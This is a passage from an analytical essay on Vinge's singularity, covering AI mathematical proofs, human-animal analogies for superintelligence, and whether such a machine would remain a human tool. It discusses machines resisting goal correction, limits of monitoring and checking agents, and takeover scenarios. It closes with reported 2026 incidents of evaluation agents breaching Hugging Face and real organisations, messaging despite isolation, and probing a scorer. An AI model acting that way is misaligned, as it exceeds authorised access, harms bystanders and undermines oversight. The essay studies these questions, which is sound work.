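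*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the written argument and the Lean code don't always match. The code often assumes stronger limits on how fast certain quantities can change, so it proves a weaker statement at those steps. The Lean check therefore doesn't establish that the written argument is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, still thought the Lean code solved the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

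#### What mathematicians had confirmed by late November

By the end of November, mathematicians had not settled the status of most of the October manuscripts. One presents a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that nobody had verified the proof, although the result had already removed some technical difficulties from the work of Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London. Kim didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

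In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and he published the proof in Lean. 72news.ru, citing a Russian newspaper, said that researchers had verified it. But Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which draws on the same *Financial Times* article, said that the assessment was continuing, though some Lean experts were fully confident. The hypothesis takes only a sentence to state, so experts can quickly compare the formal statement with the original, however long the proof is. If they agree that the two match and find no hidden assumption, they will have good reason to accept the result before anyone can explain it.

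People can't follow a machine's proof unless they can see it. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do. At the same time it published a Lean proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, is false. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 were among those who were to verify and explain this proof.

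Readers also can't reliably tell from a proof how it was found. OpenAI said that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model and reproduce the results. Outsiders can therefore confirm that a theorem is true but must still take OpenAI's word for how capable the model is.

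### Is anything here beyond human understanding?

These examples support Vinge's mild claim that progress would become harder to understand. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Earlier mathematicians sometimes published proofs that took years to understand, but they could answer questions and lecture about their thinking.

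Strong superhumanity requires more than this, because a mind of a different quality from ours should have ideas that people can't learn even with good teaching and plenty of time. People have had neither with this mathematics. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting, so at least part of the problem may be bad writing. If specialists worked on a clear version for ten years and still couldn't say why the proof worked, that would be much better evidence of strong superhumanity.

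Some of the AI's mathematics has also been quite familiar. Scientific American described a result by Astra, an OpenAI model, whose main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. One of the mathematicians behind the 2019 paper called it creative but elementary. The article attributed the success to superhuman patience in putting known pieces together. That is closer to weak superhumanity, which is human-quality thought that runs much faster. But we can't infer from a few examples what other results contain.

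A superior mind is also unusually easy to follow in chess, Go and mathematics, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning or proving a theorem, and people can quickly check whether the machine has done it. If an AI recommended a reform of the pension system, no program could certify that the reform was good, and its effects might take decades to appear. People would therefore have more reason to examine the AI's reasoning before acting on its advice. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning GPT-6 Astra writes out as it works is less informative to monitors than that of earlier models.

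## The comparison of humans with animals

Chess, Go and mathematics are narrow fields, so they give little idea of what it would be like to live beside a mind that surpasses people at nearly everything. Animals already live beside such minds, namely ours. When Vinge asked in 1993 what would happen a day or a month after the singularity, he wrote that he had only analogies to offer, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind. He used animals for four different purposes:

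- speed: people adapt much faster than animals, so superior minds would be faster again
- comprehension: people would understand superior minds no better than a goldfish understands people
- control: rabbits don't command people, so people wouldn't command a superior mind
- treatment: the ways people treat animals suggest how superior minds might treat people

Comparing humans beside a superintelligence to animals can involve separate claims about understanding, welfare and freedom. Each claim needs its own test, because one can be true where another is false. A goldfish understands nothing about its owner but may still live comfortably for years. A laboratory chimpanzee may understand its keeper rather well and still be unable to leave the cage.

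### How much faster people are than animals

In a 2008 interview, published posthumously in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge compared how quickly animals and Stone Age hunters, before farming, could adapt. Natural selection can fit one species to hunt another, but it takes many generations, whereas people could simply learn. To the local animals, he thought, people must have looked "preternaturally adaptable". He speculated that something smarter than us might gain an equivalent speed-up, which was one reason he found a hard takeoff of about a hundred hours less implausible than most of his friends did.

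Suppose, using invented numbers, that natural selection takes 100,000 years to produce a better hunter and people take 100 years to become one, a speed-up of 1,000 times. Applying the same factor again turns 100 years into about five weeks. Getting down to 100 hours takes a larger factor, nearly 8,800. The rise of humankind is a single case, so we can't infer from it whether the next factor would be 8,800, 1,000 or 3.

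The human speed-up also came from a change of method, as people began to learn from one another instead of relying on lucky mutations. A machine that thought as people do, only faster, would speed up the method people already use. That might make a very large difference, but it wouldn't be another change of method.

Vinge imagined a superhuman mind that ran on a network improving itself in an afternoon. He found a little support for this in Slammer, a 2003 computer worm that, as he remembered the studies, reached all its accessible targets around the world within about 20 minutes. But Slammer copied itself unchanged, and it exploited a flaw that Microsoft had corrected six months earlier. Its speed is evidence of how fast a finished program can spread, not of how fast a mind can invent one.

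Animals sometimes adapt faster than the comparison implies. In Britain, small birds called tits learned to open milk bottles on doorsteps, and the habit spread across much of the country in about 30 years. Vinge allowed for such cases when he wrote that animals "often" adapt no faster than natural selection. People clearly change their way of life far faster than any other animal. But the doubling calculations are a better guide to the speed of a superhuman successor than the comparison with animals, because they at least show what someone would have to measure.

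### A dog's mind run very fast

Vinge argued that strong superhumanity would involve more than faster thinking. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that even a thousand years of its thinking would yield any human insight.

Others in the 1998 discussion made the same point. Max More observed that a very fast dog still can't solve differential equations, direct a film or read one of Vinge's novels (reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*, More and Vita-More 2013). Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, wrote that if engineers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

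Real dogs give the thought experiment some support. Estimates of the world's dog population start at about 700 million. Together, that many dogs live a thousand years every 45 seconds, yet they have never produced a human insight. The comparison may be inexact, because Vinge was asking about a single long life rather than many short ones lived in parallel. However, a single long life might do no better, since the dog would have nobody to learn from.

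The same is true of people, a complication Vinge didn't discuss. A person who grew up without language or books and then thought very fast for a thousand years would probably not discover calculus. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but writing for only about 5,000. Much of what we call human insight is therefore the accumulated work of many people. But the brain matters too. When a puppy and a baby grow up in the same house and hear the same conversations, only the baby starts to talk.

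Vinge used the example of the fast dog to suggest that strongly superhuman minds would stand above us as we stand above dogs. The example fits what we can call the ladder view, that every large step up in quality opens ideas that were closed to the minds below. It fits equally well with the possibility that there is only one threshold, which people have crossed and dogs have not, and that minds above it differ only in speed, memory and knowledge. The dispute over the goldfish was about which of these two views is right.

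### Why Hanson thought the goldfish was a bad example

In his 1995 *Wired* interview, Vinge compared people after the singularity to goldfish, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. He used the example again in 2008, telling Orban that a goldfish couldn't understand what the two of them were doing when they recorded an interview. In a message of 19 September 1998, he was less definite, writing that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a person and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Those two gaps are very unequal, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago and from those of goldfish more than 400 million years ago.

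Hanson rejected the idea that comprehension follows a single ranking of intelligence. In the version of his comment that More and Vita-More reprinted, he paraphrased Vinge as claiming that "posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish", and he questioned the assumption that no creature can understand anything much more intelligent than itself.

Hanson's own account began with theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones. A pocket calculator and a programmable computer can both multiply, but only the computer can also play chess or lay out a newspaper, because people can give it new instructions. He thought animals resemble the calculator, with impressive skills but very little ability to abstract from their experience or communicate it. People combine general language with many skills, which has let new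 tools and ways of organising society spread rapidly.

On this view, whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. A goldfish fails because it can't think abstractly, whereas people can and also have sciences of mind to draw on. Hanson concluded that people could understand a good deal about a wide variety of possible minds, including many that are more capable than their own.

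He granted that the best understanding of the most successful new minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or learn them from someone who explained them. His example was quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal after only a few years of serious work. He also did not think that the limits of one brain determine what humans can understand, since groups understand things that none of their members do. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the email debate, had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, even though companies build them.

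One of Hanson's examples weakens his argument. He wrote that some really stupid computer intelligences can understand nearly anything if people explain it in enough detail, and that Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical statements, needs much less explanation. But a program can store a statement about jealousy and draw valid conclusions from it without having any idea what jealousy is. If people understood a superior mind only in that way, Vinge would be largely right.

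A better argument for Hanson's position is that dogs don't understand other dogs either, in the sense at issue here. No dog has a theory of what another dog believes, even though the two are equally intelligent. Since a dog couldn't explain any mind, including its own, its failure to explain people tells us little about the gap in intelligence between dogs and people.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. In his view, a superior mind might think faster and remember more, but people can make up for both with computers and other tools. He thought that believing people can never explain some truths, no matter how much help they have, amounts to believing in the supernatural.

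Part of the appeal of this idea comes from computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine, with the right instructions, could imitate every other machine of a very general type. As a result, a home computer from the 1980s can in principle do any calculation that a modern one can, given enough storage and time. It still couldn't steer a self-driving car, because its answers would come too late.

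Turing proved his claim about computation, but nobody has proved anything comparable about explanation. Computing and explaining are also different abilities, since someone can work through a program's calculations on paper without understanding the result. Deutsch relied instead on the record of science, in which people who evolved to gather food on the savannah have worked out how stars shine. That record is impressive evidence that human understanding reaches far, but it can't show that the reach is unlimited, because any idea that nobody could understand would be missing from it.

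### Limits of memory and time

Even if Deutsch is right that people could in principle understand any idea, a life may be too short to understand some of them. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours, and wrote 250 words a minute by its own clock, would produce that much text in about nine minutes of our time. A team could divide the reading, but if the text made an argument that depended on how all its parts fitted together, somebody would have to understand the whole.

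Paper and computers extend our memory without fully removing this problem. Most people can keep only a handful of separate items in mind at once. Long proofs get around this limit with definitions and lemmas, which pack many details into a single item. This works when someone finds good ways to group the details. If a superior mind had an idea with thousands of parts that all affected one another, and no grouping made it simpler, a person could inspect every part without understanding the whole.

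Whether the limits of memory and time matter depends on how much understanding people want. They do little to weaken Hanson's claim, which was only that we could grasp the general nature of other minds. An outline can be short even when the details are long. Most people couldn't explain how a particular bank prices its loans, but they know that it lends money to make more money. The limits are a much stronger objection to inferring from Deutsch that people could follow a superior mind's decisions as it made them.

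Bostrom accepted the goldfish comparison only in the sense that we might be unable to imagine what superior beings feel. He denied that this would prevent us from usefully predicting much of what they do.

### Vinge's intuition and his concession

Vinge admitted in his 1998 replies that he had an intuition but no "killer argument" against Hanson. He said that several of his reasons for the intuition depended on comparing superhuman minds with distributed computer systems, in which many machines work together. According to Hanson, Vinge also wrote that higher technology could allow styles of thought that might be radically different from ours, a possibility Hanson granted.

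Vinge explained the intuition a little further in his message of 19 September. He pictured distributed systems in which some processes had at least human intelligence. These processes might come and go, so it would be unclear which of them was a person and whether that person had survived. He compared the change to the growth of an embryo into a child. Describing the child as an enhanced embryo leaves out nearly everything of interest, although the child does in some way include the embryo.

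This reason for expecting difficulty is different from the one in the goldfish comparison. Much of what people know about minds assumes that each person has one body and one continuous memory, and that thoughts pass between people slowly, in words. Ideas such as promising or self-interest depend on those facts, so they might apply badly to minds that copy and merge. People would then have to find better concepts. Hanson's argument implies that they could, and Vinge and others have already managed to describe such minds, which is some evidence for his view.

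Vinge conceded that he had begun to find a more level-headed view plausible, one similar to Hanson's, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. He noted that consciousness is probably a very small part of what goes on in the human mind, and that we depend on the rest for creativity, among other things. A superhuman mind might be arranged in the same way. A huge collection of unconscious processes would sort and connect enormous amounts of information, and a conscious part not much deeper than a person would make decisions from the results. To us it would seem "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'".

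We could talk to a mind like that, and might even like it, but we would still not know why it was right. An experienced doctor sometimes feels that a patient is seriously ill before she can say what is wrong, and her colleagues learn to trust her by tracking how often she is right. People would always be in the colleagues' position with Vinge's imagined creature, which might itself be unable to explain its hunches. The concession makes a superior mind much less alien than the goldfish comparison does, but its decisions would be no easier to check.

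### What insects and elephants know about people

Hal Finney (1998) challenged the comparison of humans with insects. He argued that insects probably understand nothing at all, so it is misleading to say that they fail to understand people in particular. A fairer question is whether the simple model of the world built into an insect's behaviour works when the insect meets a person. On the whole it does. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people who would try to catch it, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived in our company. Finney concluded that although we may be "as ants" to superior minds, we may still predict some aspects of their behaviour, as ants do with ours.

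The argument is sound within its limits, but insects have succeeded through mass deaths that people couldn't accept. Pest controllers used to bait traps with glucose, a sugar that cockroaches normally like. A few cockroaches had inherited a dislike of it, so they survived and bred, and some populations now avoid the bait. The species adapted because most of the cockroaches that liked glucose died and the rest reproduced quickly. A person could take comfort from Finney's ants only if she was thinking about the survival of the species rather than her own.

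Animals can also encounter things that their model of the world does not account for. Dodos had lived on Mauritius without large predators and had no fear of people. They went extinct within about a century of Dutch sailors arriving in 1598, probably more because of the rats and pigs that came with the ships than because of the sailors themselves.

Researchers have measured how well some larger animals predict people. For *Elephants Can Determine Ethnicity, Gender, and Age from Acoustic Cues in Human Voices* (2014), Karen McComb and colleagues played recorded voices to elephant families in Amboseli National Park in Kenya. Maasai herders there sometimes spear elephants, while Kamba people, who mostly farm, seldom threaten them. The elephants were more likely to bunch together defensively when they heard Maasai men than when they heard Kamba men. Maasai women and boys, who don't usually hunt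 elephants, also alarmed them less than Maasai men did. The speakers all said a sentence with the same meaning, so the elephants must have been responding to the language or the voice.

Great apes may predict people's mistakes. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016), in *Great Apes Anticipate that Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs*, showed apes films in which a person saw where something was hidden but didn't see it being removed. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked when the person came back to search. Of the apes that looked at either of the two possible places, most looked first at the one where the person would wrongly expect to find it. The apes might have been using a simple rule, such as that people search where they last saw a thing, but that rule would still have given the right prediction.

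These findings count against Vinge's strong claim, since animals with no science can predict some of what people do. But such predictions may cover very little. An elephant can tell which voices mean danger, but it cannot know about the international ban on ivory trading that governments agreed in 1989, or about the prices and laws that determine how many poachers come. People living beside a superintelligence might likewise learn its habits but miss the decisions that mattered most to them.

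### Control, and the case of the bacteria

Vinge wrote that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". This is nearly true of the animals, since they don't direct human enterprises. However, rabbits had no part in making people or in choosing what people would want, whereas the builders of a superhuman machine would have some part in both. The comparison doesn't settle whether that difference is enough to keep such a machine under human direction.

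Nielsen questioned the related idea that the more intelligent party must dominate. He noted that people and bacteria each have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. He suggested that superintelligent machines might want some niche that people barely use, and so have little reason to compete with us. People might even benefit from them, as they have from the *Penicillium* fungus, though Nielsen added that one could equally say the fungus has harnessed us. He also suggested that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

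Vinge found the bacteria especially interesting and agreed that they are undominated. He thought that people and superhumans might share the same area, and that people might take a superhuman mind for another force of nature. Or the superhumans might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He saw a difficulty with this too, because "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in our part of the world.

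Bacteria refute the simple rule that a large advantage in intelligence brings complete control. But they survive our attempts to kill them for reasons that don't apply to people. Some kinds can divide every 20 minutes, which allows more than 600,000 generations in the 25 years of one human generation. They also exchange genes across very different types, so a defence that appears in one can spread to others. Vinge described all this in a 1996 essay, where he called the bacteria a library holding some four billion years of solutions. And although we can't get rid of bacteria, we kill vast numbers of them whenever we boil water. Human beings are much more like elephants, in that they are few, slow to reproduce and easy to harm.

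### Treatment

When Vinge considered how bad the era after the singularity could be, he wrote that human extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and told his readers to "think of the different ways we relate to animals". The comparison is a weak prediction because those ways differ so much. People give some dogs hospital treatment and experiment on others. They protect tigers in reserves but poison rats. The comparison makes cruelty and neglect easy to imagine, but it is compatible with almost any treatment, including the kindness that Good hoped to encourage with his rule about treating inferiors.

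The comparison is more useful if we ask why people treat each animal as they do. Farmers keep chickens because people like to eat them, a reason a machine wouldn't have. Orangutans lose their forests mostly because people want land for farming and timber, not because of how people feel about orangutans. A machine that wanted land or energy could displace humans for the same sort of reason. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about side effects than about cruelty.

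Vinge himself had come to doubt the comparison. In the 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies two years later, he acknowledged that many people fear superhuman minds because they think of "our human treatment of the dumb animals". He thought bacteria and business corporations were better models. In both, he argued, competition is largely about knowledge, and the losers' knowledge can survive. When a company fails, its former employees take what they know to other companies. Superhuman minds in a network might compete in the same way, with little lasting boundary between one self and another, so a mind could lose without dying.

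The picture is attractive, but it describes how superior minds might treat one another. People would share in it only if they belonged to the network, or if its other members still had a use for what they knew. When a company goes bankrupt, its patents usually find a buyer, but its older workers don't always find another job. The essay is best read as a reminder that nature offers more than one model, and that the choice of animal can decide the conclusion in advance.

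### Hinton's chicken and its critics

Public arguments about AI now often compare humans with animals. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told an interviewer in 2025 that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Because people farm chickens, the remark combines being under the control of a more intelligent species with being treated badly by it. A comparison with garden robins, which are also less intelligent than humans but aren't farmed, would be much less frightening.

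Later that year Hinton said that the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Evolution gave the mother a strong drive to respond when the baby cries. If this is a fair description, who gets their way depends on what the more intelligent one wants as well as on intelligence. That weakens the inference from chickens, but it offers limited reassurance because nobody has shown how to build such a drive into a machine.

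Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison with animals more carefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They attributed humanity's power over the rest of nature to intelligence, by which they meant skill at predicting and steering the world, and argued that a machine with much more of this skill would have the same kind of advantage over us. In their view, it could destroy people without being cruel, by using the same matter and energy for something else.

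The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had already criticised such arguments in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They held that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave us both because our ancestors were social primates who competed for rank, but a machine with a different history need not have that drive. This is a good reply to the fear that a superior mind would subdue us because superior creatures dominate inferior ones. It doesn't address the case of the orangutans, who are losing their forests even though no one wishes to rule them.

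In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill concentrated on the comparison between training an AI and human evolution. He argued that developers can test a system in many situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour, and correct it as they go, which natural selection could not do. His point also applies to the comparison with animals. If rabbits had been able to study early humans for years and retrain any that showed an interest in eating rabbits, they might have fared better. How much protection this gives depends on whether the tests would still reveal bad behaviour in a system cleverer than its testers.

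### One gap or two

The comparison with animals shows that very large gaps between minds are possible. Human and animal brains are made of similar cells and exist in the same world, yet humans produce physics and other animals can't take even the first step towards it. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the best possible, since it evolved under the constraints of fitting through a birth canal and running on about 20 watts. A gap above us therefore can't be ruled out as fantasy.

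Whether that gap would resemble the one below us is harder to settle, because the ladder and the threshold agree about every animal.

| Case | If minds form a ladder | If there is one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A dog's mind running very fast | never reaches human insight | never reaches human insight |
| A goldfish watching people | can't explain what they do | can't explain what they do |
| A person with a superior mind as teacher and plenty of time | finds some ideas impossible to learn | can learn any idea, though perhaps slowly |

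They differ only in the last row, and more observations of dogs, goldfish or chimpanzees would not settle that question, which Vinge and Hanson left open. The evidence would have to come from people trying to learn what a superior machine knows.

The threshold would also be less comforting than it sounds. Even if Hanson's argument is entirely correct, it answers only the comparison with goldfish, not the ones with rabbits and orangutans. Humans could understand a superintelligence's plans and still be displaced by them, just as a tenant who understands why her landlord wants to demolish the building still has to move out.

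## Whether a superintelligence would remain a human tool

Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote the passage almost always drop this condition. In *The human era is ending* (2023), for example, the philosopher John Gray ends his quotation just before it. But the dispute over whether a superintelligence would remain a tool is mostly about that condition. A tool here means a system whose goals and uses are decided by the people using it.

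Good had thought about how to meet the condition. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that machines able to design better machines would bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to make them aim to serve people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected "properly 'motivated'" machines to offer useful political advice, which people would need because the machines would have caused unemployment and overpopulation. He answered the objection that a machine can't have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain by saying that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive.

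The condition relies on the machine to explain how to control it. People could trust the explanation only if the machine were already honest and willing to accept control, which is most of what they were asking for. People therefore have to build docility into the machine, as Good's 1959 remark implies.

### The argument from rabbits

Vinge replied that people could no more use such a machine as their tool than a rabbit could use a person. Written out in full, the argument is:

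1. People are far more intelligent than rabbits, and they are not the rabbits' tools.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would be far more intelligent than people.
3. A being is never the tool of another that is far less intelligent.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine would not be people's tool.

Nobody disputes the first premise, and the second is true by definition. The third is the weak one, because Vinge supported it only by comparison with animals, and rabbits had no say in what people want. If rabbits had designed humans to want to dig burrows and chase off foxes, humans would do a lot of work for them despite being the superior species. People do choose what they train a machine to pursue, and no animal example shows what happens in that case.

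Existing machines are a limited counterexample. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, yet its owner decides when it plays and what it analyses. But Stockfish is superior only at chess, and it has no model of a world in which it could do anything else.

Bostrom's general reply, in 1998, was that it is a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and adopt some worthier goal. He thought that tendency was at most a feature of human psychology, which a superintelligence needn't share. Unless its makers made a serious error, it would have their values and keep them, which his track hypothesis also assumed. It would keep them because an agent judges any proposed change of goals by its current goals. For example, a father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he would be perfectly content afterwards.

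This refutes the third premise as a general rule, but it doesn't establish that the machine would be a tool. Suppose its makers build it to make people's lives as comfortable as possible, and five years later they decide they want some adventure too. Revising the machine's goal would make things worse by the standard of its existing goal, so it has the father's reason to refuse. It would still be serving people, much as a trustee carries out the will of someone who can no longer amend it, but it wouldn't be a tool, because a tool has to keep taking instructions. To keep it a tool, its makers would have to succeed in making it accept correction, as well as give it good goals.

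### When the makers miss

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), rejected the popular view that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed to draughts programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours.

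Wiener also compared intelligent machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and Wiener thought these two wishes conflict. In his example, a clever Greek philosopher must often have controlled the less intelligent Roman who owned him. The comparison has the same flaw as the one with rabbits, since the Greek arrived with purposes that no Roman had chosen. But it does show how an owner can lose control without open disobedience, by depending on the slave's judgment.

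In Wiener's best examples, machines cause harm by doing exactly what people told them to do, not by resisting them. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine trained on a war game might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival if the scoring rules differ from what the country really wants.

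Wiener added that people can correct a machine only if they understand in time what it is doing. If a mind thought a million times faster than ours, a supervisor who took ten seconds to reach the off-switch would give it the equivalent of about 116 days to think.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, explained why people would take such risks anyway. Minsky (1984), in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, expected programmers to stop writing detailed instructions and instead describe what they wanted. The more freedom they gave a program to choose its methods, the greater the danger that it would misinterpret their goal and that they would notice too late. He also doubted that people know clearly what they want. He suggested that someone given three wishes by a genie might well use the first to ask what she wanted most. If a machine could also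 make itself more powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" might put its goals ahead of ours.

Unlike the person with the genie, modern developers can test a system and retrain it many times before they depend on it. But they reward a neural network for good behaviour without writing down its goals, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

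An intelligence explosion would make accuracy more important, because each machine would pass its goals on to the next. Suppose every generation has a 99% chance of passing them on intact, independently of the others. The chance that the original goals survive is about 90% after 10 generations and about 37% after 100. To keep it at 90% for 100 generations, each transfer would need about a 99.9% chance of success. More capable designers might well make fewer mistakes, and by Bostrom's reasoning they would take great care. But they would preserve the goals they actually had, including any error the human makers had left in the first machine's goals.

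### Why rivals might prefer the unbound machine

Vinge aimed a second argument at K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge doubted that confinement would work. He thought that rules strict enough to be effective would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous version.

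Vinge was sorry to reach this conclusion, because he found the idea of built-in rules, familiar from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, a wonderful dream. He imagined "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The wishes would take about 86 seconds a day, and if the machine spent the rest of the day on its own projects, it would be a tool only during that time.

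Good eventually came to agree with Vinge. He had once written that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to Gray, he wrote in a third-person autobiographical note in 1998 that "survival" should probably be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In 1962 he had hoped to avoid rivalry between machines by having only one, controlled by the United Nations. He had even imagined an American machine and a Russian one meeting at a summit and deciding to join together.

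The competition argument is stronger than the one from rabbits, but it leaves out the cost of accidents. Suppose an unrestricted system completes 95 of every 100 tasks and a restricted one completes 85, but the unrestricted one also does serious damage once in every 100 tasks. If that damage costs a buyer more than the ten extra tasks are worth, she should buy the restricted system, so restrictions can help a product sell.

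If other people suffer the damage and the buyer never pays for it, she will choose the unrestricted system however bad the accidents are. Courts and regulators can make her pay. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the next year. No court has that kind of power over rival states in an arms race, so Good's worry about international competition is harder to answer than Vinge's remark about competition in general.

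Gray also argued that no single agent called "humanity" can steer the technology, because people have conflicting values and purposes. The reply to the rabbit argument, that people choose the machine's goals, therefore depends on which people choose them. A superintelligence that obeyed one government perfectly would be a human tool, but it could still endanger that government's enemies.

### Designs meant to stay tools

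Several researchers have argued that nobody needs to build an ultraintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that would each perform a limited task for people, such as designing a circuit or translating a contract, and deliver the result. Some services would develop new ones, so technology could improve itself very quickly, as in Good's intelligence explosion, without any single machine improving itself or having plans for the world. If Drexler is right, runaway progress doesn't imply the loss of control that Vinge expected.

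The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a related proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would build a "Scientist AI" that tries to explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would have no goal that a person could obstruct by switching it off. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

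The limit for such a check would be hard to set. If the checker allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, will cause serious harm about once every ten days. The limit has to be based on the combined risk of everything the agent does, and the risk estimates have to be accurate for very rare events.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed with the premise that advanced AI would be a separate kind of being. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they described AI as a tool that people can and should control through measures such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They distinguished intelligence from power and argued that people can prevent a capable system from acquiring much power. They also expected businesses to want control,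 because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Vinge's argument leaves out this incentive to prevent accidents, which is strongest when the business itself suffers from the mistakes.

The main objection to all these proposals is that users will pay for systems that act on their own. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems allowed to act will beat systems that only advise, because waiting for a person is slow and because a system can learn more by choosing its own experiments. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. Checking one in 20 takes 50 minutes but misses 95% of the bad actions, unless the person can tell which are risky.

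A customer can also turn an adviser into an agent fairly easily, by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve her aim and having a program carry it out. The adviser still has no goals, but the whole arrangement behaves as if it had them. Bengio's proposal could keep an AI company from building a dangerous agent by accident, but customers could still want one, so the proposal would need support from laws or from the checks that the same system could provide.

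### What agents did in 2026

According to the laboratories' own accounts, people still make the larger decisions. People set OpenAI's research priorities and supervise the research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic. Both companies choose their models' tasks and decide whether to release them. The models still fit the definition of a tool because the companies set the goals.

They had much more trouble controlling how the systems pursued those goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated. The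 same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

METR concluded that the OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles Wiener's bottle factory much more than Vinge's rabbits. The agents pursued success at the task by means nobody had authorised, but they don't appear to have rejected the goal people had given them or formed a grander one. This supports Bostrom's view that intelligence doesn't by itself produce revolt, but it also shows how little the absence of revolt protects bystanders such as Hugging Face.

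These incidents are poor evidence of how often agents exceed their authority. Most happened in tests of hacking ability, where agents are assigned to break into computers, and outsiders know only about those that somebody detected and disclosed.

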